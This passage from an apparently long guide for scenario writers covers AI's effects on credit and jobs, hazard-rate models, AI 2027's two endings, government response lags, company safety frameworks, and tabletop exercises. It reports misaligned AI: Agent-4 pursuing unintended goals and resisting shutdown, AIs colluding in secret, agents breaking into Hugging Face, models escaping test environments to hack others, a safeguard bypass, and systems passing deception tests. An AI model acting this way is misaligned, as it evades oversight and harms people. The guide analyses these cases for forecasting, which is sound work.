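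Within exposed industries, banks became warier of market leaders. The same rise in attention raised a leader's estimated default risk by about 8 per cent relative to the smallest competitor, and the leader had 3.8 per cent less drawn credit by the same comparison. A scenario in which lenders abandon a whole industry at once therefore needs a reason, such as a panic or a wave of defaults. The data end in 2024 and measure how exposed an industry is to AI, not whether each firm uses it. They also don't show whether credit fell because banks lent less or because firms wanted to borrow less.

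The ECB's November 2026 analysis, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), covers banks' and asset managers' own use of AI and their exposure to other businesses. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the analysis found that financial firms could be vulnerable because they are exposed to companies whose business AI is changing and because they rely on the same few AI and cloud providers. A failure at one provider could disrupt many lenders at once, even if they use AI for different tasks.

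Slow adoption can also cause losses. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that markets are vulnerable if "the rate and form of AI adoption disappoint", because share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. AI companies are also taking on more debt, and they buy from and finance one another, which makes it hard to tell how much real demand they have. Slow adoption therefore threatens lenders to the firms building AI, whereas the Citrini memo describes fast adoption hurting lenders to the firms that AI replaces.

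The ECB does not think a fall in AI assets would hurt banks much directly, but it warns that losses could reach them through other financial firms. One possible route is private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system. Asia Business Daily's *ECB* reports an estimate that losses on banks' loans to these funds would reach at most 1.3 per cent of bank capital, because the banks are repaid first. A writer should therefore follow the losses to the funds' investors, and then ask whether banks lend less as a result. Stress tests that hold banks' balance sheets constant leave out this change in lending.

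### How fast firms are adopting AI

Most euro-area firms use AI, but few use it heavily. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) covers an ECB study of about 6,000 firms, based on surveys in June and December 2025. Around 70 per cent reported some use, but only 7 per cent called their use significant. In Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026), two thirds of firms said their employees used AI tools, but only about a quarter said they invested in AI.

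EconoTimes reports a much lower figure from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. About a fifth of EU businesses were using some form of AI in 2025, up roughly 6.5 percentage points in a year. Weistroffer warns that such surveys aren't directly comparable, because they define AI differently and ask different firms different questions. The 7 per cent figure is probably the most useful for estimating job losses, since a firm whose staff occasionally consult a chatbot can't yet do without those staff.

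US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71 per cent more than in October, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. Employers attributed 20,992 of November's cuts to AI, more than 16 times October's number, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the same figures. The total for January to November was 142,393, 160 per cent more than a year earlier.

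However, total announced layoffs in those 11 months were down 41 per cent on the year before, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and hiring plans were up. The cuts attributed to AI equal less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 160 million US workers. For unemployment to rise from about 4 per cent to the Citrini memo's 10.2, nearly ten million people would have to lose their jobs or fail to find one.

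The layoff count can also be too high or too low. It records announcements, some of which cover several years. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to automate away 20 to 30 per cent of its supply-chain jobs by 2030. Employers also choose which reason to give, and investors may prefer hearing about AI to hearing about weak sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data did not support employers' explanations. Challenger and the data company Lightcast advised employers to name the work that AI changes. Whether an employer does this would also be a good test for deciding which layoffs to count.

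A count of announced layoffs misses people whom firms never hire. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes firms that hire less for exposed jobs from firms that redesign those jobs. Neither kind of firm has to announce a layoff. A scenario that relies on layoff announcements could therefore overstate AI's effect on existing staff and understate its effect on graduates.

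### Two opposite errors

Firms need time to adopt AI even after it can do the work. Suppose that in January a new model can replace a fifth of a company's staff. The company still has to connect the model to its records, check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If 10 per cent of its staff leave each year anyway, it can shrink by nearly a fifth in two years by not replacing them. Some writers assume instead that firms adopt AI immediately, in which case the company would lay off the whole fifth in January. The number of jobs lost is almost the same, but if the company shrinks by not replacing people who leave, few people claim unemployment insurance, and officials see weak hiring instead of mass layoffs.

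Other writers assume that firms never learn, and treat low AI use in 2025 as permanent. The share of EU enterprises using AI will pass half in 2030 if it keeps growing by 6.5 percentage points a year, or by 2028 if it keeps growing by about 48 per cent a year. In a March 2026 speech published by the BIS, the ECB's Philip Lane said that AI may spread unusually fast because firms can run it on computers and software they already have. Workers and businesses would then have less time to adapt.

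Firms can also learn to use less AI. A company that cuts too many customer service staff may lose customers and rehire, while one that keeps everyone may lose business to a cheaper rival until its lenders force it to change. A writer can allow for both by letting firms revise their plans every few quarters, based on their sales, costs and mistakes so far.

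## Governments and AI developers in catastrophe scenarios

A late response to a recession can still help, but no response can undo the harm once AI systems have killed most people or taken lasting control of the institutions that could stop them. The writer of a catastrophe scenario therefore has to work out how governments and AI companies respond to early signs of danger.

Four things must go right for them to avert the harm:

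chance of averting harm = chance a sign appears × chance officials recognise it × chance they act in time × chance the action works

Suppose a disaster gives a warning sign in 70 per cent of cases, officials notice 50 per cent of these signs, and a response made in time works in 60 per cent of cases. Whether officials respond in time depends on how long they take and on the window between the sign and the last moment when action would help. If the window is equally likely to be any length up to 12 months, an agency that needs one month acts in time in 92 per cent of cases, and a legislature that needs nine months does so in 25 per cent. The chance of averting the harm is then 19 per cent for the agency and 5 per cent for the legislature. These numbers are invented, but they show the limits of speed. An instant response would raise the chance only to 21 per cent, because some disasters give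 no sign, officials miss half of the signs that appear, and some responses fail.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI for now but build their capacity to act. If governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, it warns, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Building capacity early shortens the delay before governments can respond, and people can support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

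### Growth and the hazard rate

The *hazard rate* is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative hazard, and

chance of survival = e^(−cumulative hazard)

A hazard rate of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives an 89 per cent chance of survival.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely. They define this as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They start with a world without policy, where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If progress stopped at a level with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 37 per cent, and it would keep falling towards zero. Faster progress shortens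 the time spent at each dangerous level, which lowers the total risk if later technology is safe enough and makes no difference if catastrophe is inevitable.

Nothing in that version explains why later technology should be safe. The two economists therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety:

- consumption = technology × x
- hazard rate = constant × technology^α × x^β

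x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky technologies. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. If people instead keep their consumption constant, x halves and the hazard rate falls by half (2 × ¼).

A richer society is willing to give up more for safety, because extra consumption matters less to it and it has a more valuable future to protect. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

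The simulation starts in 1949 and puts today's hazard rate at about 0.1 per cent a year. The planner gives up nothing for safety until about 2049. In the long run, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, but the planner lets consumption grow by only 0.8 per cent, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4 per cent a year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

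In another of their examples, safety policy follows a preset schedule instead. The hazard rate equals technology multiplied by a policy factor of 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows in line with (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 per cent. If it grows in line with (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Faster growth, which makes people safer when a planner responds to technology, can therefore be fatal when policy is preset.

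### What the result depends on

The planner must value a 1 per cent rise in consumption less when society is rich than when it is poor. Otherwise the hazard rate never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the long run even under the best policy. Safety efforts must also be able to outpace the danger, which requires β to exceed α.

The result applies when all technologies speed up together. It doesn't cover a burst of progress in AI while defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses improve at their old pace.

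When applied to AI, the most demanding assumption in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is that a single planner acts for the whole world, sees the hazard rate and responds at once. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models such a failure. In its scenario, advanced AI runs the world, nobody reduces the risk, and faster growth raises the hazard of extinction.

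The effect of faster progress on risk also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. Without policy, if each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. If running many at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, faster progress adds risk. Good policy can offset this when one safety measure covers many experiments, as when a city tests its sewage for new viruses, but it helps less when every laboratory needs its own equipment.

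In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM drew a bolder lesson from the paper in *Strategy* (2026), that risk "is not eliminated by waiting" and that people have to outrun it. The newsletter left out the 2024 version's explicit caveat that the paper does not oppose regulating risky technologies. In the model, growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

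The time scale also limits what modellers can borrow for an AI scenario. A hazard rate that falls by 0.4 per cent a year takes about 170 years to halve. Greater wealth may well make voters more cautious over generations, but it won't do so during an 18-month crisis.

### What a pause buys

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies similar mathematics to a period of months. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI. In its worked example, humans have a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly losing control during an 18-month sprint from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The group suggests capping each leading company's risk at, for example, 1 per cent a month. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

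In Gan's model, the most advanced AI would have a hazard rate about 57 times the cap without new safety research. Researchers would have to halve that rate almost six times, which would take about 17.2 months with all of a company's computers working on safety. The company has at most 30 months, 18 for the sprint and 12 before the rival catches up. It can therefore meet both the cap and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30). Nobody has measured how productive it is.

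Models already in use still pose a danger during a pause on development. If the company spends the pause serving customers, it learns nothing that would make the next model safer. Gan's best-performing plans put safety research first and then resume the original path of development. Because computing power keeps growing in the meantime, the company can do so with a smaller share of its computers and use the rest for safety. One version cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, and customers lose about 13 per cent of the value of five years of service.

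A writer whose government orders a pause therefore needs to say what the companies do with their computers and how long the pause lasts.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known AI catastrophe scenario. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By September 2027 its best system, Agent-4, is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Researchers find signs of this but no proof. In October somebody leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*. The government and the company then set up a joint committee to oversee OpenBrain, and from there the story branches into two endings.

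| | Before the split | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Declines to nationalise OpenBrain, then tightens security and chip export controls | Uses the AI throughout the military and government | Makes five rival companies stop their projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain |
| OpenBrain | Keeps its most capable models for its own research | Keeps going at full speed | Shuts down Agent-4 and builds systems whose reasoning people can read |
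| China | Pools its companies' research, steals an OpenBrain model and seeks an arms control treaty | Keeps racing from a few months behind | Signs a treaty after its own misaligned AI makes a secret deal with OpenBrain's |
| Result | – | The AI kills everyone with a bioweapon | Humans survive, and a small committee controls superintelligence |

Before the leak, the White House treats nearly every sign as a reason to compete harder. When China steals the model in February 2027, the President authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese project. In August, officials draw up plans for air strikes and an emergency shutdown, but they reject Chinese overtures about a treaty. Congress issues subpoenas in October, and in the slowdown ending it approves some payments for workers who lost their jobs.

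In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. One changed vote would have produced a tie. The two endings start from the same AI and the same evidence, so they come close to a comparison of two policy assumptions. But human survival in the slowdown ending also depends on new safety methods working within a few months, and that research could fail even after a vote to slow down.

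Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending as the more plausible continuation. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point and looked for the course of events most likely to leave humans in control. They therefore worked backwards from an outcome, as bank regulators do in reverse stress tests. They did not present the two endings as equally likely, and they say they would not recommend either path.

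*AI 2027* leaves most institutions little time to respond, with three months between the discovery of Agent-4's misalignment in September and superintelligence in December. The committee takes about one month to decide. A legislature that took nine would decide six months after superintelligence, too late to change the outcome.

### What the scenario's writers have revised

The group has since changed its dates, its assumptions about competition and its advice. In notes added to the scenario, it explains that 2027 was its single most likely year for superhuman AI and that its median estimates were later. In July 2025 it moved its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers another year and a half later.

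The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors one month behind. With rivals this close, a company that slows down alone loses its lead in weeks, so a voluntary pause becomes less likely and a government order matters more. The story also departs from the original account of how OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4. One reader, commenting on a forum copy, identified two assumptions that the story explores: that Agent-4 resists and that the US government acts competently.

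In July 2026 the group published a plan, which Semafor says is titled *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" so that development takes perhaps a decade rather than a single year. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction, so it isn't evidence that governments will cooperate. In *AI 2027*, where the same group was trying to predict accurately, treaty talks fail in December 2027 because neither side trusts the other.

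### Institutions that stop responding

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that, unlike *AI 2027*, has no moment when a committee must decide. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile system. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

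The government's reaction function itself weakens over time. Suppose the share of any harm to citizens that a government offsets equals the share of its revenue that depends on their work. At first that share is 80 per cent, so a harm of 10 units leaves people 2 units worse off. Later the share falls to 20 per cent and the harm doubles to 20 units, which leaves people 16 units worse off, eight times as much as before. A writer who estimates the reaction function from past behaviour and keeps it constant would predict a loss of only 4 units.

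This is nearly the opposite of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account, in which a planner always values people's welfare and so protects people more as technology advances. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would continue to value people's welfare.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Angry voters could interrupt that progress by blocking data centres, and a deep slump could do so by cutting off the money for new chips. Governments also depend on people for votes, which AI does not replace. But governments can respond to voters about jobs and still give up control elsewhere, so these objections do not rule out these scenarios. A writer can test a scenario by stating what each institution still needs from people at each date and what people could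 withhold.

### How fast US institutions acted in 2026

Two episodes in 2026 give rough response lags for real institutions.

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company shut the models off for all customers (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it look for software flaws, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable 5 returned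 for everyone on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations the government had approved.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. Three federal bills to regulate the most advanced AI were pending in early December.

| Institution | Starting event | Action | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Release of the two Anthropic models | Order that took them off the market | Days |
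| White House | Approaching release of GPT-5.6 Sol | Asked OpenAI to limit access, and OpenAI agreed | None, since it acted before general release |
| California | Hugging Face break-in | Lawsuit | About four months, plus the time a court needs |
| Congress | Hugging Face break-in | Three bills | More than four months without a law |

The executive branch acted quickly because it could use powers it already had. Its response was crude, since an order about foreigners shut out Americans too. An export order might also miss the danger in *AI 2027*, where a company uses its most capable model mainly for internal research. The order would bar foreign staff from such a model but let their American colleagues keep using it.

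The order lasted 18 days. If the two models had carried a hazard of 1 per cent a month (an invented figure), withdrawing them completely for 18 days would have avoided about 0.6 percentage points of risk. Any larger benefit had to come from what Anthropic and the government fixed in the meantime. A writer should therefore state how long an emergency order lasts and what would end it, as well as its date.

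President Trump had also signed an executive order setting up a framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. ABC News described the framework as voluntary and unfinished. If it works, the government's recognition lag could become negative, because officials would learn of a danger before the public could use the model.

The federal government responded more slowly to the break-in. According to Forkast, the Congressional Research Service confirmed that no federal guidance covered such problems with AI agents. The US standards agency was still collecting comments and did not expect to finish its guidance until 2027 or later. The Federal Trade Commission had brought no enforcement cases specific to agents.

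Companies can also be slow to recognise an incident. Members of Congress asked the Speaker of the House for hearings in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. They wrote that Anthropic's models had left their testing environment to hack others on three occasions, and that the company had failed to detect this "for months". Even if a government responded within days of learning about such an attack, its response would come months after the attack happened.

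Two episodes are too few to support precise estimates. For a US scenario, a reasonable starting range is days to weeks for an executive order under existing powers, several months for a state lawsuit, and most of a year or longer for a federal statute. Congress could move much faster after a disaster with many deaths, as it did with the economic rescues of 2008 and 2020, but in a catastrophe scenario even that may be too late.

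### Safety frameworks as promises to respond

Several AI companies have published *safety frameworks*, which are announced reaction functions that specify what the companies will do if their models reach certain dangerous capabilities. For example, a company might promise stronger security once a model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. A scenario that assumes companies will keep these promises may be wrong, because companies can rewrite their frameworks, and some have done so just as the rules were about to constrain them.

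Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In May 2025 it applied the policy's third level of safeguards to a model for the first time. A revision that took effect eight days earlier had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required safeguards to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. It argued that pausing its models made little sense while competitors kept developing theirs.

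OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before it first treated a product as having high biological capability. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025.

Companies had good reasons for some of these changes, since the first versions described tests and dangers that nobody yet understood well. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept part of their promises by adding safeguards when their models came close to the thresholds. But companies did not keep the commitment to stop, which was the most expensive one.

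A writer could therefore assume that a company usually adds the safeguards it has promised, perhaps in a narrower form, and seldom halts development on its own. OpenAI's clause about competitors means that one company's response also depends on what the others do. If the least careful developer in the story releases a dangerous model, the writer has to check whether the others may then lower their standards.

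Some company leaders have asked governments for help with this problem. In a statement reproduced by Clark, signatories including the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders from Google and OpenAI asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their request makes it more plausible that companies would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone, though signing a statement is much easier than stopping.

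### Do warning shots produce action?

Many scenarios rely on a *warning shot*, an incident that reveals a danger while people can still prevent something worse. The members of Congress who wrote to the Speaker hoped the 2026 incidents would be one, calling them a possible "canary in the coal mine".

Warnings have sometimes led to new safety laws. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The following June, Congress passed a law that required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Legislators already had a text to work from because a reform bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The three AI bills could give legislators a similar starting point after a larger disaster.

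Other responses weaken over time. In 2014, about four months after accidents with anthrax and other germs at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It replaced the pause with a review process in December 2017. Examples like these also make warnings seem more effective than they are, because people forget most of the incidents that didn't lead to new rules.

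Officials may also draw the wrong lesson from evidence that AI is dangerous and want it more. In *AI 2027*, both governments try harder to win the race after OpenBrain's model is stolen, though the theft could have persuaded them that the race was out of control. When OpenBrain shows an earlier model to the government, officials are most interested in how it could help them in cyberwarfare.

The evidence is often ambiguous too. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is misaligned. A test raises an alarm for 90 per cent of misaligned systems but also for 30 per cent of safe ones. If the alarm sounds, the chance of misalignment is:

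(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 = 43 per cent

The risk has more than doubled, but the system is still more likely to be safe than not. A committee that stops at every such alarm will be wrong more than half the time, but it will do nothing if it waits for proof. OpenBrain's researchers face this difficulty because their tests for deception produce false alarms. A capable misaligned system might also learn to pass the tests, so passing them would be weak evidence of safety.

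If a warning shot changes policy in a scenario, the writer should explain who sees it, why they blame AI, and which existing power or draft law they use to respond. The writer should also include a version in which the same people see the same incident and don't change policy.

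## Using games and expert panels to estimate responses

When a scenario describes a crisis with no close precedent, the writer can ask people to act it out. In a *tabletop exercise*, players take the roles of officials or executives and respond to a fictional crisis that a facilitator reveals in stages. The writer can also ask a panel of experts what would happen if AI advanced by a stated amount. Games are most useful for showing what officials might do and what would delay them, while panels are better for estimating how large the effects would be.

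### Running a tabletop exercise

Suppose a writer uses a game to estimate how quickly Congress would send households money after a wave of AI-driven layoffs. The players need roles with conflicting interests, such as the Treasury secretary, the Speaker of the House and the Senate opposition leader. Someone should also play the large employers, because otherwise the layoffs in the game will follow a preset schedule whatever the government does.

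Every team starts with the same facts about unemployment, inflation, public debt, existing law and the date of the next election. The facilitator then releases news on a fixed timetable, for example a month of events every 15 minutes. Some of this news should be ambiguous or wrong, because real officials work from early estimates that statisticians later revise. A notetaker records each decision, when the team made it and what the players believed at the time.

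The writer repeats the exercise with new teams, keeping the facts and the news the same. Two people who didn't play then code the notes separately, using categories they chose before the first run. The results for five teams might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Team | Recognises a slump | Votes for aid | Size of aid, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 3 | Month 5 | 2% |
| 2 | Month 2 | Month 9 | 1% |
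| 3 | Month 4 | Not within 12 months | 0 |
| 4 | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3% |
| 5 | Month 5 | Month 11 | 0.5% |

Team 3 has to stay in the results, because the average for the other four teams, just under eight months, would make Congress look faster than it was in the game. It is better to report that two of the five teams had acted by month six and four by month 12. Team 2 saw the slump first and still needed seven months to agree, so better data would not have helped it much.

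In a game, players can vote in a minute for a programme that agencies would need months to deliver, so estimates of the implementation lag should come from real programmes.

### What the AI exercises found

RAND, a research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Each "Day After" exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Girven, a member of the team, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

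*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

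The players' responses depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought they could not do both. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A writer working on a similar story would need to decide whom officials suspect first and how long they stay wrong.

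Beliefs mattered just as much in six runs of another RAND scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who expected a lasting advantage for whoever built it first favoured more aggressive action. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them.

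Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. The UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila helped run the exercises. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded its developer. The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting their own failure. A scenario writer could use either problem to explain a slow response.

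*Intelligence Rising* is a longer-running game about competition between AI companies and between the United States and China. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Facilitators' impressions are a good source of developments to include in a scenario, but a weaker basis for estimating how often each one happens.

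The AI Futures Project used about 25 tabletop exercises in preparing *AI 2027*. In its game, one player controls the AI, whose goals are drawn at random and may be misaligned. The organisers sometimes decide in advance how a government will behave. In one session, an unusually worried and competent US government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the worried and competent government, but it had less leverage and lost easily to the AIs. One session of each can't establish much, but the design is useful for testing how a policy assumption changes the story. It can't be used to estimate how likely a government is to behave that way.

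Governments and legislators are starting to play these games too. In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The US Army brought together executives from 14 technology companies and the military's Cyber Command for a game set in 2027, according to Breaking Defense. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in 2025.

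These exercises are all about security, and economic ones are harder to find. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a 2026 workshop in Washington where more than 40 participants imagined 2030 with growth nearly doubled and underemployment up from 8 to 14 per cent. Policymakers there predicted more unrest and thought retraining would not be enough. Windfall Trust also planned a workshop with the Bank of Korea for July.

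### How closely players resemble officials

Role-playing has a respectable record of predicting decisions. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green published a test using six real conflicts. People who acted out the conflicts predicted the actual decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for game theorists and 28 per cent for people who only read the descriptions and guessed. The result supports using games, but the participants only had to pick the decision from a short list, while a scenario writer also needs to estimate its date and size.

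The players in an AI exercise may not be much like the people who would make the real decisions. Across the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. One run had only one official among its 12 players. RAND reasonably wanted a broad mix of people to generate ideas, but a president's advisers would be a narrower group with more to lose.

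The exercise also asked for only "light roleplay". Players represented their department's interests but could depart from them, and they chose among options that imaginary staff had prepared. They then made a recommendation to a president who never had to accept it. Some players doubted that the government could shut down so many systems at all. No player had to win a vote in Congress or defend a shutdown order in court. The game therefore stopped too early to measure the full response lag. With only two turns, a week apart, it could not have measured the decision lag well either.

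Public opinion came up in only two of the four runs. AI companies seem to take it more seriously. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that leading companies are running war games, apparently to prepare for a political backlash against their products. A game that leaves out companies can also miss part of the response. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) used five exercises to study how businesses and civil society might fill gaps left by governments.

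### Language models as players

A writer who can't recruit 50 officials could have a language model play them. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models of the time with human experts in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion or just name the team's actions. In the simulated discussions, the players barely engaged with one another. The models also failed to reflect differences in players' backgrounds and preferences, which are the main reason to repeat a game with new people.

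Newer models reason better, but they don't necessarily act like typical officials. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In about 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. No government has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis since 1945. The invented crises may have been harsher than most real ones, and no human teams played them for comparison, but the 95 per cent figure is still not a sound estimate of what governments would do.

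Models are still useful for rehearsing a game, finding gaps in the rules and suggesting moves that the organisers missed. Running one model 1,000 times shows very precisely how that model plays, but it isn't equivalent to running the game with 1,000 teams.

### Asking a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners ran the largest recent panel on AI and the US economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

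| Group | Growth a year in 2025–29, if progress is rapid | Growth a year in 2045–49, if progress is rapid | Typical respondent's 10th–90th percentile range for 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists also expected rapid progress to reduce the share of adults working or looking for work from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. The survey attributes about half of that fall, or around ten million jobs, to AI.

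The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how the Fed or Congress responds. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI, but left them to make their own assumptions about policy. Each forecast is therefore an average over the policy responses that the forecaster thinks likely. Some economists cited policy responses as a reason to expect growth close to its past trend. A writer who treats the 55 per cent as the outcome without policy, and then adds a rescue package, counts part of the policy response twice.

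Economists can also give the same forecast while disagreeing about whether policy affects the outcome. Suppose one economist expects participation to fall to 50 per cent without a strong response from Congress and to 60 per cent with one, and thinks the two cases equally likely. This economist would forecast 55 per cent on average, and so would another who expects 55 per cent whatever Congress does.

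The same problem affects one of the survey's main findings. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how fast AI will progress. Some of that disagreement could be about how governments will respond, but the scenario forecasts alone can't show how much.

The survey includes separate questions about how six policies would change growth and participation, both in general and under rapid progress. Those answers are closer to what a scenario writer needs. Respondents also said which policies they supported, though their support doesn't predict what Congress will pass. About 72 per cent of economists favoured retraining for workers affected by AI, and about 14 per cent favoured a job guarantee.

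A better question for this purpose would specify both AI progress and policy, such as "If progress is rapid and Congress passes no new aid before 2030, what will participation be?" The panel would then answer again for a stated aid package, and separately estimate the chance of each policy response. The Windfall Trust workshop instead fixed the economic outcome and asked what would follow. A writer could use a panel to estimate job losses, then give that estimate to players as a starting fact.

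### Reading a panel's numbers

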